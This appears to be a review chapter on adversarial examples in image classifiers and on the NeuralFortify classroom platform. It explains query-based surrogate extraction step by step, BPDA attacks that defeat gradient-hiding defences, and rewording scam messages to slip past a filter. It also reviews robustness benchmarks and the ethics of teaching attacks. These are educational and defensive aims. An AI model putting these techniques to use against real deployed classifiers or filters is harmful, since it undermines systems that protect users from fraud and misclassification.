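Faults like the visor can sometimes be repaired, if somebody knows which features should count. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) tested a method that generates altered images and uses a teacher's feedback on them to correct a classifier. On a dataset with a built-in misleading feature, the classifier improved with feedback from a person, and also with feedback from two simulated teachers with relevant knowledge. Random feedback reduced its accuracy to chance.

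Any future study of the game should measure misplaced distrust as well as misplaced trust. Researchers could show pupils 20 new predictions, 15 right and 5 wrong, and ask which ones they would rely on. They would need to count the correct predictions each pupil accepted as well as the errors each one caught, because a pupil who rejected all 20 would catch every error. To find out whether the spoofing caused the distrust, they could compare the results with those of a second class that spent the same hour training classifiers.

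## NeuralFortify (2026): attack, defend, then attack again

NeuralFortify is a browser platform for American pupils in grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14), described by Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) in *AI Security Literacy*. Learners fool a classifier, then protect it and find out whether the protection works, whereas a round of Breakable Machine ends once somebody has fooled the classifier. The platform has two modules with three levels each.

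| Module | Level | What the learner does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defend the AI (images) | Attacker | Fools an image classifier with changes that stay within a perturbation budget |
| Defend the AI (images) | Spy | Trains a copy of the classifier, using only its answers, until the two agree 80% of the time |
| Defend the AI (images) | Defender | Adds a defence, then faces an attack that takes the defence into account |
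| Fooled (scam messages) | Scammer | Rewords a real scam until the filter misses it |
| Fooled (scam messages) | Detective | Judges messages and compares the verdicts with the filter's |
| Fooled (scam messages) | Scam-Buster | Sets the filter's threshold on an inbox with known answers |

### The gap it claims to fill

Yocam and colleagues argue that earlier classroom tools stop once the model is broken, and that only experts' work covers how to test a defence. They check seven earlier works or groups of works against five requirements, such as a sequence that leads from attack to defence and separate roles for students, teachers and administrators. Only their own work meets all five, but this proves little because they chose the requirements.

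The comparison leaves out AdvEx, which lets learners attack an ordinary network and a defended one side by side. Northern Illinois University's *Secure-AI Project*, a high-school curriculum, also has a module on adversarial attacks and ends with a project in which students build a small "secure AI" system. But both are for older students, and neither has the learner install a defence and then face an attack designed to get round it, so the claim seems fair if it is narrowed to those two points.

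The platform illustrates a competency framework, a list of what people should be able to do at each stage of learning. Its six dimensions are permission and norms, data and privacy, threats and manipulation, trust, technical attacks and defences, and disposition (whether a learner stays sceptical without giving up on AI). Each has three levels. In the technical dimension, a novice recognises that a small change can break a model, an apprentice carries out an attack and applies a defence, and a practitioner tests the defence with an attack designed for it. A school administrator at the practitioner level should ask vendors which attack they tested against to support any claim of robustness.

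### Copying a model by asking it questions

The Attacker level resembles adversarial.js and uses the same network, MobileNet V2. In the new Spy level, the learner sends images to the classifier and uses its predictions to train a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first. An attacker can read all of the surrogate's weights, so FGSM and PGD work on it directly. The attacker then tries the resulting images on the original classifier.

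Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) introduced this method of training a surrogate from queries in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. For handwritten digits, it works like this:

1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send the images to the target model and record the label it gives each one.
3. Train the surrogate on these images and labels.
4. Make a new image from each old one by moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the surrogate's score for the recorded label.
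5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 800 after three. Step 4 saves queries by choosing images that reveal where the target's output changes. When Papernot and colleagues sent random noise instead, the surrogate didn't learn to imitate the target.

They tried the attack on digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's online services. With 800 queries and a simple linear surrogate, they made FGSM images at ε = 0.3. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%. Both models misclassified only about 8% of ordinary digits, so the attack accounts for most of the errors.

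The Spy's score is the surrogate's fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the target. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes fidelity from accuracy. Suppose a target labels 70 of 100 photographs correctly. A surrogate that copies all its answers, including the 30 mistakes, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 70%. A model that labels all 100 correctly has a fidelity of 70% and would fail the Spy level. Jagielski and colleagues note that high fidelity makes attacks more likely to transfer to the target.

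The 80% goal is realistic, since most of Papernot and colleagues' surrogates agreed with their targets on 77% to 83% of test digits after ten rounds. But agreement on ordinary images doesn't guarantee agreement on attacked ones, which are what matter to an attacker. A teacher should have pupils attack their surrogate and count how many of the altered images also fool the target.

Pupils may also need to hear that the restriction to queries is only a rule of the game, since the classifier's weights are already in their browser, as with adversarial.js. An attacker would really face this restriction if a company kept its model on a server.

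### How a defence can hide gradients without protecting

In the Defender level, the learner adds an input defence, which alters each image before it reaches the classifier. One example is JPEG compression, which looks promising because saving the famous panda picture as a JPEG can erase its perturbation.

A defence can stop FGSM either by making the classifier's answer harder to change or merely by making it harder to compute the right direction in which to perturb the input. In the second case, the classifier may be as fragile as before.

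The linear model from the first worked example shows the difference. It has 784 weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and it gives one image a score of +2, which means class A. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1, and the score stays at +2. A very small change to a pixel now almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM does not change the image. The model therefore appears to resist FGSM at every slider setting.

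The attacker can instead leave out the rounding when computing the gradient. The signs are then nonzero again, and the attack moves each pixel by 0.05. If the image's grey values are spread evenly between the rounding levels, about half the pixels cross to the next level and change by 0.1, while the others round to the same level as before. The average change is still 0.05, so the score falls by about as much as it did without the defence.

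| Attack with ε = 0.05 | Score afterwards | Predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM on the undefended model | −1.92 | B |
| FGSM on the defended model | +2 | A |
| FGSM on the defended model, with rounding left out of the gradient | About −1.92 | B |

This trick is the simplest case of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. If g is the defence and f the classifier, the attacker runs the image through both as usual but computes the gradient as if g returned its input unchanged:

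∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

If a defence changes the image more, the attacker replaces g with a smooth function that behaves similarly, again only when calculating the gradient.

Rounding sometimes works. In a digit made only of pure black and pure white pixels, it undoes every change smaller than 0.05. But ordinary FGSM fails whether the defence protects the model or only hides the gradient, so a learner can't tell from that failure which is happening. NeuralFortify's second attack, which is similar to BPDA, helps the learner find out.

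### Nine defences, seven with hidden gradients

The lesson comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). They examined nine defences from papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the seven that relied on hidden gradients, they broke six completely and one partially, while keeping to each paper's limits on the attacker.

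They found three ways a defence can hide its gradients. The table gives an example of each, with the accuracy the defence's designers measured and the accuracy under the new attack.

| Why the gradient is useless | How the attacker gets round it | Example | Accuracy before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A step such as rounding has no useful derivative | Replace the step with a smooth one in the gradient calculation | Transforming photographs before classification | Over 60% → 0% |
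| The defence changes the image at random on every run | Average the gradient over many random versions | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% → 0.0% |
| A long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode | Replace the chain with a simpler function in the gradient calculation | "Purifying" the image with a second network | 46% → 9% |

Hiding the gradient can even weaken a defence that works. One group combined adversarial training with an encoding of pixel values that had no useful gradient, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

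The two defences that didn't hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of small photographs correctly at a budget of about 8/255.

Each new attack was adaptive, meaning the attacker designed it after seeing the finished defence. Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that don't require a new attack. Gradients are probably hidden if one large step works better than many small ones, if a black-box attack works better than a white-box one, or if an attack with an unlimited budget still sometimes fails.

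Pupils could check the second sign with their surrogate from the Spy level. If images made on the surrogate fool the defended classifier more often than a direct attack does, the defence is probably hiding the classifier's gradients. Papernot and colleagues saw this with defensive distillation, which stopped FGSM attacks made on the protected model but not those made on a surrogate.

The Defender level could still mislead a learner whose defence survives the second attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round 13 more defences, even though the designers of those defences had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A ready-made attack in a web page can show that a defence is weak, but a defence that survives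 it may still fail against an attack designed specifically for it.

Progress since then has been limited. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but is hard to apply to large models and protects poorly against types of attack not included in the training.

### Worse than guessing

Yocam and colleagues ran their own test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained a small convolutional network three times from different random starting points, then attacked all 10,000 test images with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD. The table shows the combined accuracy of the three networks.

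| Budget ε | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no attack) | 79.3% | 79.3% | None |
| 1/255 | 41.1% | 34.9% | 6.2 |
| 2/255 | 19.7% | 8.1% | 11.6 |
| 4/255 | 5.8% | 0.2% | 5.6 |
| 8/255 | 2.3% | 0.0% | 2.3 |
| 16/255 | 2.1% | 0.0% | 2.1 |

An accuracy of 2.3% is far too low for the perturbation to have only destroyed information. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so random guessing gets 10% right, and losing information would lower accuracy towards 10% but no further. With 10,000 images, chance would rarely move it by more than one percentage point.

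A pupil who guesses on a test with ten options per question also gets about 10% right. To get every question wrong, the pupil would have to know the answers and avoid them. In an attack, the program uses each image's correct label to compute the gradient, so it can steer the model away from that label.

At ε = 2/255, a vendor could truthfully report this network's robust accuracy as 19.7% or 8.1%, depending on the attack. A useful claim therefore specifies the attack, the data, the norm, the budget and the number of steps. Even then, a stronger attack might lower the figure, because accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst one.

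The particular trained network matters too. At 8/255, accuracy under FGSM ranged from 1.4% to 3.1% across the three networks, which differed only in their random starting point. Because of these results, Yocam and colleagues changed their framework so that advanced learners who report a robustness score also name the attack and the evaluation.

NeuralFortify claims that its results reproduce, on a classroom scale, the argument of Athalye's and Tramèr's groups about adaptive attacks. That goes too far, because the network had no defence for the attacks to adapt to. The table shows something different and simpler, that a strong attack gives a lower figure than a weak one. If anything, it suggests that this network's gradients are not hidden, since many small steps did better than one large one and PGD reached complete success.

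The experiment also doesn't show how a defended network would score. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such networks by accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that *VanillaBench* (2026) calls widely accepted as a strong test. In the March 2026 leaderboard figures that *Auto-ART* (2026) reports, five networks still classify 63% to 66% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255. These networks are much larger than the classroom one, so the comparison isn't exact. But a pupil who sees only the column of zeros could wrongly conclude that no defence works.

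### Rewording a scam and setting the threshold

The scam filter in Fooled uses a list of 473 words. It converts a message into 473 entries, each 1 if the corresponding word appears and 0 if it doesn't, and a small network turns these into a score. Word order, repetition and words outside the list don't affect the score. A learner in the Scammer level can therefore lower the score by replacing suspicious words with ones that aren't on the list. Scoring takes less than a millisecond, so the score can update as the learner types.

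The new message must still be a scam, though. Deleting the request for money may fool the filter, but the message then no longer works as a scam. A classmate could check this by reading each version and saying what the sender wants the recipient to do.

Fooling people is a separate skill from fooling classifiers. *These Students Tricked Teachers With Phishing Emails* (Klein, 2026) describes a test email that students sent to 164 employees of a Kentucky school district. It looked like an urgent notice from an instructional coach. It relied on authority and time pressure, which an email can convey without using suspicious words.

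In the Scam-Buster level, the learner decides how high a message's score must be before the filter blocks it. Yocam and colleagues tested a filter that takes the same kind of input on 1,673 text messages that it hadn't seen in training.

| Threshold | Genuine messages blocked (false alarms) | Scams missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 36 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lets through 13 more genuine messages and 18 more scams. The filter is equally skilled at both settings, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does to the user. The higher setting is better only if a false alarm does at least 18 / 13 ≈ 1.4 times as much harm as a missed scam. Somebody waiting for a message from a hospital might accept more scams, while somebody who has already lost money to one might prefer the lower setting.

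NeuralFortify lets the learner deploy the filter once its F1 score reaches 80%. F1 combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × scams caught / (2 × scams caught + false alarms + scams missed)

Suppose 200 of the 1,673 messages were scams. At 0.3 the filter would catch 182, for an F1 of 92%, and at 0.7 it would catch 164, for an F1 of 90%, so both settings would easily pass the 80% rule. F1 treats missed scams and false alarms as equally bad, an assumption learners should question. The rule prevents careless settings, but teachers still need to ask pupils to defend their choice, as the framework does at its highest level.

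### No evidence from learners yet

Yocam and colleagues collected no data from learners and do not claim that NeuralFortify works. They present it as proof that such a platform can be built on real models. They also have not validated the framework. They derived its six dimensions from earlier frameworks and research, and nobody has yet built a test of whether the six are separate abilities.

Their survey evidence comes from adults and teachers. For example, only 34.5% of American teachers reported that their school had an AI policy, and 20.8% of adults said they had lost money to an online scam. These figures support the need for such lessons but can't show whether these lessons help.

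The same caution applies to the platform's "struggle index", which is meant to show teachers who needs help. It combines a pupil's score with time taken, attempts, hints opened and idle periods, so a pupil who opens every hint out of curiosity might appear to be struggling.

The authors disclose that they also sell NeuralFortify to schools by subscription. This gives little reason to doubt the attack results, since the data and code are public and anyone can repeat the test. It gives more reason to be careful with the claim about a gap in earlier work, and to want somebody else to run the first trial.

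Yocam and colleagues plan to have educators review the framework, interview pupils as they work through questions, test the six dimensions statistically, and finally measure learning before and after pupils use the platform. Comparing two classes would show whether the later levels are worth the time. One class could complete only the Attacker level, while the other spent the same total time on all three levels. Both would then see a new defence that had stopped FGSM and explain whether this proves the model is safe.

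### Should children learn to attack models?

Every technical skill in NeuralFortify can do harm as well as good. Yocam and colleagues acknowledge this and say that anyone who teaches pupils to attack a model must also teach "why and when they should not". Ethics is therefore part of all six dimensions of their framework. The principle is sound, but they give teachers little guidance on applying it. They set out three levels for every dimension and separate versions for teachers and administrators, but no levels for ethics.

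Computer security teachers have debated this for longer. According to *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023), many companies in 2005 opposed teaching students to attack systems, but such exercises in controlled settings are now routine. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews arguments that they are necessary for training defenders, provided that institutions add codes of conduct, supervision and certification. Most of this experience comes from universities and professional training, so it doesn't show what is suitable for a 12-year-old.

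Radziwill, Romano and colleagues (2015) take the worry about age seriously in *The Ethics of Hacking*. They describe a Canadian who broke into his school board's computers at 14, went unpunished, and was later caught hacking the national tax agency as a university student. His lawyer argued that the first episode had taught him that hacking was acceptable. Radziwill and colleagues still favour teaching hacking, because people who learn on their own are less likely to think about the ethics. The Canadian's case partly supports them, since no adult gave him a clear response when he was 14.

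Figures from British schools suggest that insider data breaches rarely depend on technical skill. In *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, analysed 215 reports of insider data breaches in education. Students caused 57% of them. Stolen login details accounted for 30% of all incidents, often because a student had guessed a weak password or found it written down. Only 5% involved sophisticated techniques. The ICO lists dares, notoriety, revenge and rivalry among children's motives, and a lesson on gradients is unlikely to strengthen any of them.

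The image module therefore seems to carry little risk. The Scammer level needs more care, because a child can try a reworded scam on a real person without any software. The level's filter is far too simple to teach anyone how to beat a commercial one, but pupils still practise improving a message meant to steal from someone. Teachers could keep the messages inside the platform and, before pupils start typing, discuss the person who would receive such a message.

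Pupils also need to be told that they have permission to attack only what is on the platform. In one of the ICO's cases, three students aged about 15 or 16 broke into a school system that held information on more than 1,400 pupils. They said they were interested in cyber security and wanted to test their skills. NeuralFortify would have given them a legal place to do that, but they would still have needed to know this rule.

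## What a changed prediction shows about a model, and whether it holds for current ones

When a label flips in a playground, learners tend to draw one of three conclusions:

- Someone who searches for a bad input close to this one can make the model fail.
- The model often fails on ordinary inputs.
- The model sees nothing in the picture that a person sees.

The changed prediction supports the first claim but is almost no evidence for the second. The third depends on why such changes happen, which researchers still dispute.

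### Worst-case error and ordinary error

Ordinary error is the share of unaltered test images x that a classifier f gets wrong, so that f(x) ≠ y. Worst-case error is the share for which *some* permitted change spoils the prediction:

f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An attack succeeds if it finds at least one allowed version of a photograph that the model gets wrong, which is a very weak condition. A budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph take up to 17 values, so a single photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

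RobustBench lists both kinds of accuracy for CIFAR-10, and they don't always go together.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Under attack, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Small network with a provable guarantee (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |

The undefended network classifies 94.78% of ordinary photographs correctly but gets every attacked one wrong. The small network from 2020 does much better under attack but gets more than half of ordinary photographs wrong. The undefended network is the better choice for sorting holiday pictures, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs matters little for a filter that people are trying to get past.

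A learner can measure ordinary error only on unaltered images chosen without regard to how the network classifies them. The undefended network would misclassify about five of 100 such photographs.

### Is the model too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks' near-linear behaviour, which lets many tiny changes add up across a picture's thousands of pixels. Earlier explanations had focused on nonlinearity and overfitting. Near-linearity can also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. If two networks learn similar weights for the same task, a pattern that pushes an image across one network's decision boundary will often push it across the other's.

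*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tested the linear account directly. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear, meaning they are exactly linear within small regions of image space and change slope at the borders. If the linear account were strictly true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed significantly more borders than a path in a random direction.

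That is strong evidence against the strict version. A looser version could still be true, because the number of borders doesn't show how much the slope changes at each one, and a line made of many short pieces can be nearly straight. FGSM often succeeds with a single step, which suggests the slope is fairly steady over short distances. PGD does better with the same budget, as the NeuralFortify experiment showed, so the slope can't be constant.

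### Predictive features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to the data. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that mean nothing to people. If a small perturbation can reverse such a pattern, an attacker can use it to change the prediction.

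They define a feature as a function h that turns an image x into a number h(x), scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · h(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make y · h(x) as low as possible. In the invented example below, both features are always +1 or −1 on ordinary photographs of dogs and cats.

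| Feature | Agrees with the label | Average of y · h | Largest shift an attack can cause | Average under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of the ears | 90% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Faint texture in the fur | 95% | 0.9 | 2 | −1.1 |

A classifier that only has to do well on ordinary photographs should rely more on texture, which indicates the wrong animal in an attacked image.

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

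1. Train an ordinary network on a set of photographs.
2. Assign each training photograph a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network assign the photograph to its target class.
4. Replace the correct label with the target. A person now sees what looks like an unaltered dog labelled "cat".
5. Train a new network on these altered photographs and their new labels.
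6. Test the new network on the original, unaltered test photographs with their correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10 and with a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked photographs, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

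A person would reject both altered training sets as mislabelled, but networks trained on them classified clean CIFAR-10 photographs far more accurately than the 10% expected from guessing.

The fixed-rule result is the most surprising. Every dog in that training set has the label "cat", so a network that learned what dogs look like to us would call the test dogs cats and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to identify cats in ordinary photographs. On this account, the altered panda contains real evidence for "gibbon" that people can't use.

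In another experiment, which worked in the opposite direction, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a new training set. Its images produced nearly the same embeddings in that network as the original photographs did. A new network given only ordinary training on these images resisted attacks reasonably well. When they built the images from an undefended network instead, the network trained on them had good ordinary accuracy but almost no robustness.

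The features could also explain why attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. A pupil on NeuralFortify's Spy level may likewise succeed because the copy and the original have picked up the same faint patterns.

### Replies and rival accounts

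One objection is that the perturbations may also carry some visible features. Goh measured this leakage for the random targets and found it could account for a small part of the test accuracy. Leakage is less likely to explain the fixed-rule result, because the visible shapes in that set point to the wrong class.

Goh also showed that the formal definition of a useful but non-robust feature is too loose, because it includes features that merely combine a robust feature with useless noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that a network trained on such features would not have recognised clean photographs.

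Nakkiran's reply limits the claim most. He constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are bugs in a particular model. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their account doesn't cover every case. They need only the weaker claim that useful non-robust features exist, since models trained in the ordinary way will keep using them unless something discourages it.

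The relabelling experiment also doesn't rule out the linear account. In the 784-pixel linear model from the beginning, an FGSM perturbation is the pattern of the weights' signs. A second model trained on images carrying that pattern would learn roughly the same weights and so do well on clean images. The linear and feature accounts are therefore compatible, since small changes can add up linearly to form a feature that the model uses to classify images.

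*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, concludes from the experiment that these features can't be accidents of one training set. That seems right, but it doesn't make them safe to rely on, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. A texture that predicts "cat" in both could still fail on pictures from elsewhere, just as a glass visor predicts "astronaut" only in certain pictures.

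Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a geometric account of adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many independent directions this set extends in. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. If the network's "cat" images fill nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

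Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller sets, as the account predicts. But Salvatore and colleagues' sampling method weakens this evidence. They start from random noise and change it until the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident almost immediately, so its samples are still nearly pure noise, which varies in every direction. A high count is therefore partly another sign that the network is easy to fool, and may not be the cause.

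In their simplified mathematical model, the squared distance from a random image to the nearest "cat" is about 500 when the set of "cat" images has few dimensions and about 50 when it has nearly all of them. A perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has a squared length of only 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3. The model therefore explains why more dimensions bring the set closer, but not why it is as close as attacks show.

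Researchers haven't settled on one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

### Do the same perturbations sway people?

Perturbations can also affect people, which makes the third conclusion look weaker. Elsayed and colleagues showed that they can sway people who see a picture for a fraction of a second, and Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reported an influence on human judgement in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. But a photograph that completely fools a network can bias a person only slightly, without changing their answer.

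Other experiments asked people to guess what label a machine would give a picture. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they could do so reliably for many kinds of picture, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes that interpretation. It finds that agreement between people and machines was weak and highly variable, and attributes much of it to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. Agreement fell almost to chance under tighter controls.

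The second paper's controls make it better evidence on whether people and ordinary networks see images alike. In any case, people can guess a classifier's answer without being fooled themselves. For example, someone can work out that a classifier will call a yellow-and-black pattern a school bus without thinking the pattern is one.

Images altered to fool a defended network can also mislead people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network and fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 photographs. Three team members then classified those 2,629 altered images and averaged about 64% correct. They did markedly better on the unaltered versions, so the images' small size alone doesn't explain their mistakes.

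Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images "invalid" because the human judges and GPT-4, which also took the test, could no longer reliably recognize the original object. In 39% of these, most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network. For example, the attack had changed a horse so that it looked like a different animal to people too.

| | All 10,000 attacked images | Without the 727 invalid images |
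| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimate for people assumes they would correctly label every image the network did, so it is probably a little high. Three researchers from the same team are also a very small sample. Still, removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points and leaves a 17-point gap, so bad test images don't explain why people do better.

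The attack also targeted weaknesses in the network, not in human vision. Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system, so the comparison can't show how people would fare against an attack designed for them.

The third conclusion is therefore too strong. Ordinary networks use patterns that people don't, but they may also use recognisable ones, and the errors of well-defended networks sometimes look like mistakes people tend to make. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar sign when they altered noise until networks confidently assigned it to a class. For most networks the results still looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

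### How robust image classifiers are now

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network that ranks first on RobustBench as of April 2026. It correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary photographs and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. Networks scoring between 63% and 66%, like those *Auto-ART* reports, rank only thirteenth to twentieth.

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Ordinary accuracy | Best listed robust accuracy |
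| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure comes from *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 comparison that uses RobustBench's data. It can't be compared directly with the other two, because its budget is half as large. It may also be slightly too high, because it is the AutoAttack score of a network that uses MeanSparse, an extra processing step added after training. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that took the extra step into account. That network therefore ranks second on RobustBench, although *VanillaBench* still treats it as the most robust.

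The leaderboard covers only the networks that it lists, and none of them is newer than 2024. A better one may exist elsewhere.

More data and larger models account for much of the progress since Mądry and colleagues' 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million images generated by other models. They estimate that the usual ten-step attack on the training images makes each training step take nine times as much computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also points to gains from larger networks on ImageNet.

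To predict how far this can go, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of many training runs. For artificial images of perfect quality, it is:

L = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

L is the loss, which combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays constant. According to this formula, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, close to the estimate for people. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

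That is up to a billion times the computation behind the record network, and a curve extended so far could easily be wrong. A better training method would also change the curve. The formula is more convincing as a reason not to expect size alone to solve the problem soon. Bartoldson and colleagues also used it at a smaller scale to build a network that was about one percentage point more robust than the previous record-holder and less than a third its size.

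Defended networks usually make more errors on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* compared 186 of them with undefended networks, and none matched the best undefended accuracy on its dataset. On average, they were between 3.5 points (CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget) and 17.5 points (CIFAR-100) less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one.

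A high robust accuracy also applies only to the kind of change tested. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which shifts in hue and saturation, with brightness unchanged, reduced networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Such shifts can far exceed an L∞ budget and still leave the object easy for a person to recognise.

### Models that combine images and language

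CLIP, a model trained on images and text, doesn't need a fixed list of classes. It turns a picture and a sentence into embeddings and measures their cosine similarity. To classify a picture, a program compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the best match.

A real photograph of a cat typically has a similarity of about 0.3 to a simple description, and white noise has about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues changed noise images until the similarity exceeded 0.6, though the images still looked like noise to people. The method worked equally well for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Training on a huge collection of captioned pictures had evidently not removed the weakness.

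The evidence on chat models is more limited. In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 correctly classified 44% of the 2,629 altered images, compared with about 64% for the three people. But the attack had targeted another network, so this result doesn't measure GPT-4's accuracy under a direct attack, which could be lower.

Both models are also old (CLIP dates from 2021 and GPT-4 from 2023), and neither result gives an error rate for a chat model of 2026. Size alone may not have fixed the problem, since *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust. Salvatore and colleagues expect a similar problem with text, where many meaningless strings of words could lead a model to predict the same next word.

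### What carries over from a small model

A digit playground shows that a guided search can find a small change that makes a highly accurate model fail. This still holds for current image classifiers trained without a defence. The undefended network on RobustBench misclassifies every attacked photograph, and CLIP has the same weakness, so it isn't limited to small networks with ten classes.

The numbers for digit classifiers don't carry over to ImageNet classifiers. On the same pixel scale, the ε of 0.3 used for digits is 19 times the ε used for ImageNet. Defence also looks easier on digits. Mądry and colleagues' digit network kept 89% accuracy under their strongest attack, while the best listed ImageNet network keeps 62% at a far smaller ε.

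A teacher could correct most of this with one table. Students would record the accuracy of an undefended and a defended network on the same 100 photographs, first unchanged, then with random noise of size ε, and then under PGD with the same ε. The first column measures ordinary error, the second shows that most changes of that size do little harm, and the third shows how much harm a search for damaging changes can do. Students should also label some of the attacked images before seeing the correct answers, to check whether the attack has changed what the picture shows.

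For a chat model, the class would first have to agree on what counts as a failure, because the model can describe a picture in many correct ways. A question with a fixed set of answers, such as "Is this sign a stop sign or a speed limit?", makes the result easy to judge. Students could show the model a picture that fools a small classifier. A correct answer from the chat model shows only that this attack didn't transfer to it. To find out whether the chat model resists attacks, somebody would have to search for a picture that fools that model.
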